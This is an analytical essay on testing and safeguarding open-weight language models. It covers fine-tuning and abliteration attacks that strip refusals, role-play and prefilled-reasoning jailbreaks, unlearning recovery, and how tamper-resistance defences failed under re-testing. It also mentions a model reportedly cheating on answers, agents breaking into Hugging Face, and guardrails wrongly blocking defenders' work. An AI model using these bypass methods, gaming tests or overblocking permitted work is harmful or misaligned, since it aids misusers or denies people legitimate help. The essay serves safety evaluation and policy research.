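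For the argument about other open-weight models, OpenAI compared a retrained gpt-oss with rivals that it hadn't retrained or, in most cases, given a web browser. This unequal treatment made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. If the retrained gpt-oss scores *G* on some test and the best rival scores *R* as released, OpenAI measured *G* − *R*. To know what the release adds, it would need *G*\* − *R*\*, where *G*\* and *R*\* are the highest scores an attacker could get from each model.

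Since *R*\* is at least as high as *R*, comparing gpt-oss with unmodified rivals exaggerates what it adds. Since *G*\* is at least as high as *G*, any weakness in OpenAI's attack leads to an underestimate. The exaggeration is probably larger, because OpenAI worked hard on gpt-oss and not at all on the rivals, and this supports the release. Confirming it would have required retraining the rivals too, which the researchers didn't have the capacity to do.

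The comparison also depended on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the work, and OpenAI cited their results as confirmation that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The same test scores might have made gpt-oss look like a bigger step a few months earlier.

Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if no single one is a large advance. Suppose each new open-weight model scores three points higher than the last on a biology test, a difference within the margin of error. Every developer could honestly report no significant advance, yet after ten releases the best model would score 30 points higher. They therefore want developers to consider how dangerous a model is in absolute terms as well as how it compares with its rivals.

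### How Thinking Machines Lab assessed Inkling

The American company Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, in July 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which the company published about two weeks later, explains how the model was tested. The company ran its own tests and a fine-tuning study "to elicit worst-case capabilities", and four outside organisations examined the model. One of them, the safety group FAR.AI, looked at weapons and hacking. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

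This conclusion is much harder to check than OpenAI's because Thinking Machines Lab published no scores for the altered copies and didn't specify the attack budget. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes the copies as "refusal-suppressed variants", made to estimate what the model can do with its safeguards removed. They resemble the copy of gpt-oss that OpenAI trained only to stop refusing. If Thinking Machines Lab didn't also train Inkling in biology or hacking, it measured something closer to a helpful-only model than to the worst fine-tuned variant.

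The company's own comparison gives its conclusion some indirect support. Inkling scored 87.2% on the hardest set of GPQA questions, while three rival open-weight models scored between 88.8% and 91.1%. A model that trails its rivals in general science probably doesn't lead them in dangerous biology, though a developer could have trained it unusually well in one field.

But the argument is almost entirely about what Inkling adds to existing models, and those models have improved a lot. In August 2025, OpenAI reported 80.1% for the larger gpt-oss on the same GPQA questions. The scores aren't perfectly comparable, because the two companies ran the test separately and Inkling is several times larger. Even so, a model that was unremarkable among open models in July 2026 would have been well ahead of gpt-oss a year earlier. The gradual increase that Wallace and colleagues warned about could happen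 this way. To rule it out, Thinking Machines Lab would have to publish an absolute limit and show that the altered Inkling stays below it.

Thinking Machines Lab went further than OpenAI in one respect, by considering whether a model could be more dangerous than its rivals because it is easier to use or customise, even if its test scores are no higher. Wallace and colleagues had acknowledged that their scores did not capture such differences. Inkling's size makes it harder to misuse in one way. Even the compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of processor memory, spread over several expensive chips, while the larger gpt-oss fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Customers can also fine-tune Inkling without owning this hardware through Tinker, the company's service, but the company can monitor what they do there and cut them off.

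This account is thin, but most developers provide less. Casper and colleagues found that makers of open-weight models seldom report any tests of altered versions.

### What fine-tuning reveals that prompting misses

Testing an altered copy can be useful even if users will only ever send prompts. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared attacks that alter a model with attacks that only change its prompt, using the same models for both. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and used eight unlearning methods to erase biology that could help someone make a weapon. They saved copies at different stages and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models.

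They then tried to get the knowledge back with 11 attacks. Five used only prompts, and six altered the model's weights or its internal activity while it was running. The table gives the share of multiple-choice biology questions that the original model and three of the altered models answered correctly. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
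|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Unlearning by representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Unlearning by erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Unlearning by random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |

Fine-tuning showed that the model in the second row still contained most of its knowledge of the subject, although a tester who used only prompts would conclude that it contained almost none. The researchers used at most 128 examples and 16 weight updates, far too little training to teach a model this much biology from nothing. For six of the eight methods, a single update raised the score by more than 25 points.

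Prompting misses so much partly because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible prompts of 20 tokens, and the one that works may look like nonsense. With fine-tuning, the tester doesn't have to find that prompt, because training changes the model directly to make the wanted answers more likely.

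The results also suggest that developers can use fine-tuning to anticipate prompt attacks nobody has found yet. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then tried an attack it had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. Che and colleagues found a similar pattern when they attacked nine versions of Llama that differed in their refusal training.

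A provider of a hosted model could use this as a safety margin. If even a fine-tuned copy can't do something dangerous, a clever prompt is less likely to make the released version do it. Che and colleagues compare this to designing a building to carry several times its expected load. But they found the pattern in experiments on versions of one small model, and it had five exceptions. It might not hold for a hosted model many times larger.

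### Why the worst case could be worse

A fine-tuning test may overestimate what people can do with prompts, but it can only underestimate what they can do with fine-tuning. Call the set of all attacks possible within a given budget *A*, and let *C*(*a*) be what the model can do after attack *a*. The worst case is

*W* = the highest *C*(*a*) for any attack *a* in *A*

A tester tries a few of these attacks, and the best result is *M*. Since those attacks are all in *A*, *M* can't be higher than *W*. The two are equal only if the tester tried the best possible attack, and there is no way to know whether that happened. A larger budget gives the attacker more attacks to choose from, so *W* can't fall as the budget grows.

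If an altered copy crosses a danger threshold in a sound test, the developer knows that the model can be made that dangerous. A result below the threshold is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that these particular attacks failed.

Wallace and colleagues list several things they might have missed. They had little specialist data, and the hacking puzzles included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They used fairly simple supporting software, although other researchers had improved hacking scores by dividing the work among several copies of a model. They also didn't train gpt-oss on the dangerous documents OpenAI had filtered out at the start, though an attacker with access to such material might.

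The researchers had some evidence that this last omission didn't matter much. OpenAI's hosted model o4-mini had seen about twice as much biology in its initial training as gpt-oss, yet gpt-oss did about as well on the biology tests after the researchers removed both models' refusals in the same way. This makes it less likely that an attacker could gain a lot quickly by putting the missing material back, but the researchers didn't try it.

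Standard testing tools have the same limits. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, FAR.AI's guide to software that compares models with and without their safeguards, acknowledges that it covers only two attack methods: fine-tuning and directly disabling the model's tendency to refuse. Hossain and colleagues cover more, including fine-tuning that teaches a model to obey jailbreaks and attacks in several languages. Testing more attacks makes it less likely that a tester has missed a much more effective one, but can't rule out that possibility.

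The measured score can also be too high. METR reports that an early version of ProtocolQA overestimated what models could do, and OpenAI had to correct it and rerun the tests. If testers make 20 altered copies and report only the best score, that score will be partly luck. They can correct for this by retesting the best copy on new questions. Neither problem changes the argument about *W*, which concerns what a model can do rather than its score on one noisy test.

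Because no test can establish the worst case, a developer needs to know how far the fine-tuned model scores below the threshold and how much a better attack might raise that score. If several different attacks produce about the same score, and spending more on them doesn't help, a large further gain is less likely. When Wallace and colleagues checked this for hacking, none of the three other methods they tried added more than four percentage points. On that evidence, a model 20 points below the threshold would be fairly safe, but one three points below would not. Nobody outside OpenAI can make this calculation for biology, because the company hasn't published its threshold.

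OpenAI can't withdraw gpt-oss, so the margin it left in August 2025 also has to cover every attack method that people invent later.

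## Whether worst-case testing wrongly cancels credit for safety training

Suppose two companies each release an open-weight model, and the two models are equally good at dangerous tasks. One company spent months training its model to refuse harmful requests, while the other hardly tried. If testers rate each model by its worst fine-tuned variant, both get the same rating, because the fine-tuning removes the first model's refusals. But most people who download a model use it as released, and in that version the difference between the two companies' work is obvious. The objection to worst-case testing is that it rates a model by what a few unusual users could do to it and gives the careful developer no credit for stopping the rest.

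A safeguard can deserve credit even if some people can get past it. An insurer may charge less for a house with a good lock, even though a locksmith could open it. If refusals stop most would-be misusers, a model that has them is safer than one that doesn't, and giving both the same rating hides that difference.

Others think that removable safeguards deserve no credit, at least on open-weight models. Justin Cappos came close to saying so when he called them "effectively meaningless". Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) write in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that bad actors can "trivially subvert current safeguards". Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version, meaning one altered to stop it refusing requests. If he is right, the comparison with a lock fails, because one person can remove a model's safeguards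 and give everyone else the altered copy.

The disagreement depends mainly on how many people who would misuse the model can get an altered copy, and on what share of the harm the people with such copies would cause.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, and its refusals stop 90% of those who can only type prompts. If *a* is the share of misusers who can get a copy without refusals, the number who get help is

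1,000 × [*a* + (1 − *a*) × 0.1]

Everyone with an altered copy gets help, and so does one in ten of the others. On a hosted model that customers can't fine-tune, *a* is zero and 100 people get help. If the developer publishes the weights and 5% of misusers can alter them, all 50 of those people get help, along with 95 of the remaining 950, for a total of 145. If some of the 50 share their altered copies, so that half of all misusers can get one, the total rises to 550.

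| Model | Misusers with an altered copy | Misusers who get help | Misusers stopped by refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, no fine-tuning | 0 | 100 | 900 |
| Open weights, only skilled users have altered copies | 50 | 145 | 855 |
| Open weights, half can get an altered copy | 500 | 550 | 450 |
| No refusal training at all | Not needed | 1,000 | 0 |

The objection looks strong in the second row, where a model with no refusal training helps nearly seven times as many misusers as the carefully trained one, yet a worst-case test gives both models the same rating. Even in the third row, refusals stop 450 people.

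Counting people, however, treats every misuser as equally dangerous. Suppose the 50 people who can alter a model would cause 95% of the expected harm. Refusals on the open-weight model stop none of these 50 people but 90% of the others, who account for the remaining 5% of the harm, so refusals prevent 0.9 × 5% = 4.5% of the total. If half of all misusers can get an altered copy, the figure falls to about 2.4%, because only 500 of the 950 less skilled people still face refusals.

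Refusals would work much better on a hosted model, even against skilled attackers. Suppose the skilled 50 get past them half the time, roughly the success rate the *International AI Safety Report* gave for sophisticated attackers with ten attempts. Refusals then prevent half of the 95% of harm that comes from the skilled group and nine-tenths of the 5% that comes from the others, or 52% of the harm in total. In this example, publishing the weights lowers the share of harm that the same safety training prevents from 52% to 4.5%.

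Nobody has measured the 95% figure, though it matters a great deal. People who are good at altering models may not be any better than others at causing harm. A trained virologist may know nothing about machine learning, and OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns the help a model gives to novices. Persistence is a more likely link between getting around refusals and causing harm. Someone who spends months preparing an attack that could kill thousands has time to look for an altered model, while someone who types an angry question on impulse may give up after one refusal and is also less likely to carry out such an attack. Most of the danger of severe harm therefore plausibly comes from people whom refusals on an open-weight model wouldn't stop. The harm from scams or harassment is probably spread more evenly between persistent and casual users, so refusals prevent more of it.

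### How easily people can get an altered copy

For models that run on ordinary computers, reporting from 2026 makes the third row look more realistic than the second. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times investigation republished by the Irish Times, describes how the Financial Times used a tool called Heretic to remove the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. Google told the newspaper that abliteration was a known technical challenge for all open models. In *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, published by WXXI News, NPR reported that a user only has to give Heretic two lines of instructions. If altering a model is that easy, far more than 5% of misusers could probably do it themselves.

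People who want a model without safeguards may not need to remove them themselves. NPR counted over 6,000 abliterated models, which have been altered to stop them refusing requests, on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. CBS News later counted more than 8,000. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created the abliteration tool Heretic, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025, and had downloaded them 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of that model's release. These are Weidmann's own figures, and he has an interest in showing that his tool is popular and effective.

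Even if the download figure is accurate, it doesn't mean that 13 million people have an altered model. One person can download dozens, and automated systems often fetch the same files repeatedly. The larger gpt-oss model alone has drawn more than 3 million downloads a month, so it would reach 13 million in a little over four months. Most users of open models therefore do seem to use unaltered versions, as the objection assumes. But misusers have the most reason to look for an altered copy, because the released version refuses their requests. The share of misusers who have one could be much higher than the share of all users.

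There is little direct evidence about misusers. NPR describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. On a cybercrime forum, a user recommended Heretic to someone who wanted to use AI for scam calls. These cases show that some misusers know about altered models, but not how many do.

The evidence from image generation is stronger. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. In that field, at least, misusers don't mostly stay with the released version. The pattern may not hold for the largest language models, which are much harder to run.

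GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.AI launched in August 2026, is one of these. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* points out that running an altered copy at a useful speed would take enormous computing power. Many people could therefore download the file but not run it usefully. For the biggest models, the 5% case may be closer to the truth for now, although a well-funded criminal group could rent the hardware.

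The assumption that refusals stop 90% of people who only prompt may be too generous for such a model. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's refusals 64% of the time with a prompt that had the model play an autonomous attacker. When Anthropic wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning for it, the attack worked 92% of the time. Neither method changes the weights. If every misuser without an altered copy used the role-play prompt with the same success, the second row's total would rise from 145 to 658. Anthropic sells hosted models that compete with GLM-5.3, so independent tests would be useful.

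### What the GLM-5.2 comparison supports

The best real example in favor of counting safeguards is GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.AI released in June 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* relays TechCrunch's account of a test by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. On hacking and biology tasks, GLM-5.2 trailed two leading closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, by only a few months. But it refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that the most capable models are not the ones that pose the most risk.

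Rating these models on capability alone would place them close together, even though one would help a user who typed in a hacking request and the other would not. That difference matters to anyone deciding whether to offer them to the public.

SaferAI's unfinished benchmark can't establish how good Opus 4.7 is at hacking, because a refusal doesn't measure skill. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) provides better evidence on that point. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

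CAISI's results also suggest that GLM-5.2 had more refusal training than SaferAI's test showed. CAISI gave the model 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks. CAISI then gave it ten tasks that involved building attacks on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.2 never refused these, probably because they had no stated criminal purpose. A developer who counts refusals towards a rating therefore has to test whether the model refuses realistic tasks as well as openly malicious requests.

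Test results for Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, were split in the same way. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the officially released model refused none of the 13 simulated attacks that the security company Irregular ran it through. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 with its own set of harmful requests and found that it refused about as often as Anthropic's models did.

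Anthropic then abliterated a copy of GLM-5.3, and its refusal rate fell to 6%. The altered model could still do most of its normal tasks, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). This is close to the comparison between a careful and a careless developer, because on Anthropic's requests GLM-5.3 looked like a well-trained model as released and much like a model with no refusal training after one alteration.

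Refusal training alone therefore can't explain the gap SaferAI found between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic trained Opus to refuse and also keeps the weights, so users can't undo the training. If Z.AI had trained GLM-5.2 to refuse as often as Opus does, the released version would have been safer, but anyone with the weights could still have undone that training. Papadatos doesn't treat better refusals as a complete solution either. The Next Web quotes him as saying that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

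### Hosted models and stolen weights

The objection is mostly right about hosted models, because a customer who can only send prompts can't make the worst fine-tuned variant. If the provider's monitoring catches half of the 100 misusers in the example before they do harm, 50 remain. A developer can't monitor or stop the 145 who get help from the open-weight version in this way.

Safeguards on hosted models do fail. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a provider that learns of a jailbreak can try to block it for everyone, while an altered copy of a model on someone's own computer keeps working.

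Theft of the weights is a better argument for ignoring safeguards on a hosted model, because a thief gets past both the monitoring and the refusals. Suppose safeguards prevent 80% of the expected harm while the weights are secure and none after a theft, and the chance of theft is 10%. If the potential harm is the same either way, the safeguards prevent 72% of the expected harm overall. The credit would fall to near zero only if theft were almost certain.

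This calculation may give safety training too much credit, because the people best able to steal a model may also be its most dangerous users. That is a reason to require strong security for any highly capable model, however reliably it refuses harmful requests. Under its framework, OpenAI bases security requirements on capability in this way and still counts safeguards when deciding on release. A developer with weak security should claim less credit for safety training.

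### Releases that nobody can take back

A developer can't recall an open-weight model, so the model's risk rating has to hold for as long as people keep copies. The share of misusers who can get an altered version on release day matters less than the share who can get one a year or two later. Noam Schwartz, the head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing guardrails used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop could now do it. His company sells protection against misuse, but the Financial Times' ten-minute test of Llama 3.3 is consistent with his claim. If a developer had assumed in 2024 that only 5% of misusers could get an altered copy, that estimate would soon have been too low.

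Refusals can still delay misuse. If altering a model takes a month, or few people can run the altered copy at first, defenders have longer to fix the flaws it could exploit. That would justify some credit for a short period, but not a permanently lower rating, because the developer can't withdraw the model when the period ends.

Developers can gain more time by releasing the weights later than the hosted service. *Open Technical Problems* recommends partial access before full release, so that a developer can look for unexpected uses and change its plans. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights because of the risk of cyberattacks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* describes a two-week delay for additional safety testing. During such a delay, the developer can monitor how people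 misuse the hosted version, but it still has to test what they could do by altering the weights, because monitoring can't reveal that.

### When the worst variant adds little

Some developers of open-weight models argue that even a fully exploited version would add little to what people can already get. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam's chemistry knowledge was comparable to that of other open-weight models and stayed at the level of publicly available science. It also considered practical barriers to misuse and how widely available similar models were.

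If the worst fine-tuned variant of a model adds little severe risk, the developer can release the model whether or not it refuses harmful requests, and a carefully trained model can reasonably get the same severe-risk rating as a carelessly trained one. The dispute over credit for safety training matters when the worst variant is dangerous and the developer wants refusals to make the release acceptable.

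An argument about marginal risk can also go out of date quickly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that US and UK government institutes tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, in July 2026. On 41 tasks in ExploitBench, a test of building software attacks, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so 20 times on average. According to the article, this suggests that the alarm about open-weight models might exceed the threat.

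GLM-5.3 launched the following month. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, it built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricts access to for fear of misuse. The two sets of tests may not have used the same methods, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, a developer couldn't safely have predicted from Kimi K3's failure what the next open-weight model would do. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

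A developer working out the marginal risk of a release should count a closed model in the comparison only to the extent that misusers can get dangerous help from it. For example, Mythos Preview's abilities don't make GLM-5.3's release harmless, because most criminals can't use Mythos Preview.

Open weights also help defenders, which a worst-case test doesn't measure. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its investigation because the guardrails on advanced closed models had wrongly flagged its work as an attack and blocked it. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, wrote in a July letter that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Papadatos considers the benefit to defenders overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware group can. These arguments concern whether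 to release a model. They give no reason to credit its refusals, and refusals hindered the defenders in the Hugging Face case.

### Three rules for counting safeguards

A developer could count no safeguards, every safeguard in the released version, or only those that an attacker with the expected access can't easily remove. The table applies each rule to the worked example. The first three rows show the number of misusers who get help, and the last shows the share of harm that remains when the skilled 5% account for 95% of it. Under the third rule, refusals don't count for open weights, because people can easily remove them.

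| Case | Actual result | Count no safeguards | Count all safeguards | Count those not cheaply removable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, no fine-tuning | 100 people | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Open weights, 5% have altered copies | 145 people | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Open weights, half have altered copies | 550 people | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Open weights, skilled 5% cause most harm | 95.5% of harm | 100% | 10% | 100% |

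If a rating counts no safeguards, a developer can't improve it by training the model to refuse test questions. This approach suits measuring capability and making decisions about security. It is far too severe as a rule for releasing a hosted model, because it overstates the number of people who get help by a factor of ten in the first row.

Counting everything in the released version works for a hosted model if testers attack the safeguards hard enough, but it can badly understate the risk of an open-weight model. CAISI acknowledged this limit when it tested GLM-5.2, calling its safeguard results a lower bound because it measured only how easily people could misuse the model through prompts.

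The rule based on removability gives the right answer for the hosted model but overstates the number of people helped by the open-weight ones. In the second row, it leaves out 855 people whom refusals stop, so the objection still partly holds. This error is serious if the rating is meant to predict how many people will get harmful answers, but it shrinks to 4.5 percentage points if the rating is meant to predict severe harm and a small group causes most of that harm. When deciding about severe risks from open weights, underestimating the danger is also worse than overestimating it, because the developer can't correct the mistake later.

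A developer could give refusals partial credit by estimating how many misusers would use the released version unaltered. But it would need to know how many can get an altered copy, how much harm those people would cause, and how both figures will change over the model's life. Nobody has good estimates of these for severe misuse. The developer would also be making the estimates used to decide whether it can release its own model. Until there is better evidence, it is safer to give no severe-risk credit for refusals that people can easily strip from an open-weight model.

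The rule should define "cheaply" by the cost of making the first altered copy, because everyone else can download that copy. If removing a safeguard costs $100,000 and 1,000 misusers download the result, that is $100 per misuser, and the downloaders don't have to pay it. A test limited to what a typical misuser could afford would not account for this sharing.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes classifying likely attackers before an open-weight release. Such a profile should also cover people who alter models without wanting to hurt anyone. Weidmann told NPR that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would lock in their power, and that he was working to keep his tool Heretic available if sites such as Hugging Face took altered models down. A profile of only criminals and terrorists would leave him out, even though his tool affects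 what they can get.

According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice should give outside evaluators access to the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations. The institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) notes that signatories base their release decisions on whether the systemic risk is acceptable. A developer can follow both provisions by measuring capability without safeguards and then, when deciding whether to release the model, counting the safeguards that should hold for the planned release.

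The credit a safeguard deserves can change as access to the model widens. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing models in tiers, with openness depending on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. A developer might first let customers send prompts, then let them fine-tune the hosted model, and finally publish the weights. Refusals could count in the first tier to the extent that tests show they resist jailbreaks. They would lose most of their credit in the second tier, though monitoring would still count. In the third tier, neither would count for much against severe misuse.

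The developer can still publish a separate result showing how well the released version refuses harmful requests. A school or business can then see which of two equally capable models is less likely to give a harmful answer in ordinary use. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, for example, covers the model's hacking ability in one chapter and its safeguards in another.

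## Which safeguards still work after fine-tuning

If a rating counts only the safeguards that people can't easily remove, it excludes ordinary refusal training on open-weight models. Researchers have tried two main ways to improve tamper resistance, the degree to which a safeguard keeps working after someone alters the model's weights. One is to train the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks until the attacks stop working. The other is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that the model has little of it to reveal even if an attacker gets past the refusals.

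### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) proposed a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who has the weights and can fine-tune them for, say, 500 steps, or updates to the weights. They also assumed the attacker wouldn't use a large fraction of the computing power used in the original training, since someone with that much could train a model without safeguards.

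TAR first gives the model an ordinary safeguard. To restrict knowledge about weapons, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct so that text on dangerous subjects scrambled its internal activity. This lowers the model's scores on those subjects, but a short round of fine-tuning can restore them, which TAR's second stage is meant to prevent.

It consists of two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, the software copies the current model and fine-tunes the copy on dangerous material for 64 steps, as an attacker would. In the outer loop, it measures how much the copy has recovered, calculates which change to the weights would have made the attack less successful, and makes that change to the original model. It then discards the copy and starts again with other attacks. The researchers went round the outer loop 750 times. The whole procedure searches for weights that

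minimise λ₁ · E[*L*_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · *L*_retain(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. *L*_TR is high when the attack has succeeded, and E averages it over the attacks. *L*_retain is high when the model has become worse at harmless text or processes that text differently internally. The two λs set the balance between these goals, and were 4 and 1 for biology.

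Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the result of 64 updates may not be feasible, so TAR instead treats the attacked copy's weights as the original weights, θ, plus a fixed change. A correction calculated for the copy can then be applied directly to the original.

The choice of *L*_TR mattered a great deal. When the researchers used it to make the attacker's error as large as possible, the model learned to make the error shoot up during the first few steps of an attack, after which the attack recovered and carried on. Training the attacked copy to spread its predictions evenly over all possible next words worked better, and eventually held the attack back for all 64 steps. The failed version was an early example of a defence that blocks the part of an attack it was trained on and little else, a problem other researchers later found repeatedly.

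Tamirisa and colleagues tested the finished models on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge that is close to what a weapon-maker or hacker would need but not itself hazardous. Random guessing would get 25% of the questions right. They ran up to 26 different fine-tuning attacks, usually of 500 steps each.

| Subject | Score with no defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attack (average) | Best rival defence after attack (average) | General knowledge lost under TAR |
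|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 12.6 points |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 11.7 points |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 7.5 points |

These results were much better than any earlier method had achieved in the same tests, but the method also lowered the biology version's score on harmless subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%, which is a large loss to accept for a safeguard.

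A low average score can also include some attacks that fully succeed. If each of the 26 attacks on the biology version either restored the full 70.5% or left the score at 28.1%, four or five successes would produce an average of about 35%. A real attacker would use one of those and ignore the rest. The actual results were less clear-cut, but Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR's resistance varied when attackers updated only a small set of added weights, or used some training speeds that the simulated attacks hadn't covered.

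TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded about 64% of the time against the protected model and 73% against the ordinary one. The protected model's conversation score also dropped from 8.1 to 6.3.

The first version of the work reported resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, according to *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024). The revised version claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

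### Keeping the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, and varied which text they left out.

Their filter had two stages. First, they used a language model to draw up a list of keywords from about 24,000 documents on subjects related to biological threats, and flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. In the strictest version, they removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, they passed flagged documents from the last part of training to a small classifier, which let through the ones that looked harmless. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model, so the extra computation is not much of an obstacle.

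The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on general knowledge and common sense, but they scored no better than chance on a form of the WMDP biology test in which the model judges each possible answer separately. The researchers used this stricter form because a model can get 46% of the questions on the standard test right by always picking the longest answer.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over about 10,000 steps. The models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas defences added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles didn't restore the biology, but it quickly weakened circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on dangerous subjects.

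Fine-tuning can quickly uncover knowledge that a model still holds, but it has to teach a filtered model the material from the start.

It is less clear how much protection this gives. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the model's training data, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can manage 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly manage thousands more at little extra cost. They expect getting good data to be harder, and point out that WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on theirs. That sum also paid for test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need, but actually hazardous material could be harder to collect than a harmless stand-in.

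O'Brien and colleagues also confirmed that filtering can't stop a user from supplying the missing information. When the prompt included a relevant research summary, the filtered models could answer questions about it nearly as well as other models. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the documents. The researchers note that someone who can already find the right documents has less need of the model. That is reassuring if the attacker needs only simple facts, but less so if the model could combine many documents into a working plan.

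The researchers also tried to go further than filtering by training on versions of the dangerous documents that another model had rewritten with false information. They hoped this would make the real facts harder to learn, but it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the fake documents still familiarised them with the test's vocabulary.

These results all come from fairly small models that had not been trained to chat or use tools, and the tests were almost entirely multiple-choice questions. A much more capable model might work out some of what the filter removed, but these experiments can't show whether it would.

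### When other researchers ran the attacks

Qi and colleagues at Princeton and Google re-tested TAR and an earlier defence called RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal activity on harmful requests towards random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that a protected Llama 2 model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their software had always presented the examples in the same order, so Qi and colleagues kept the same model, data and settings but shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times. Trying different random orders was enough to make RepNoise fail, and TAR failed in the same way.

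An attacker can rerun the fine-tuning at almost no cost, so even a defence that survives 80% of runs would probably fail at least once in five independent attempts.

Other small changes also reversed the original results, including different fine-tuning software, slightly different training settings, and a new layout for the test questions. The layout result weakens any claim that a model has lost its knowledge, because reformatting a question can't teach the model the answer. Qi and colleagues still thought the defences might make attacks harder in some cases, but they objected that the developers' claims went well beyond the attacks the developers had tried.

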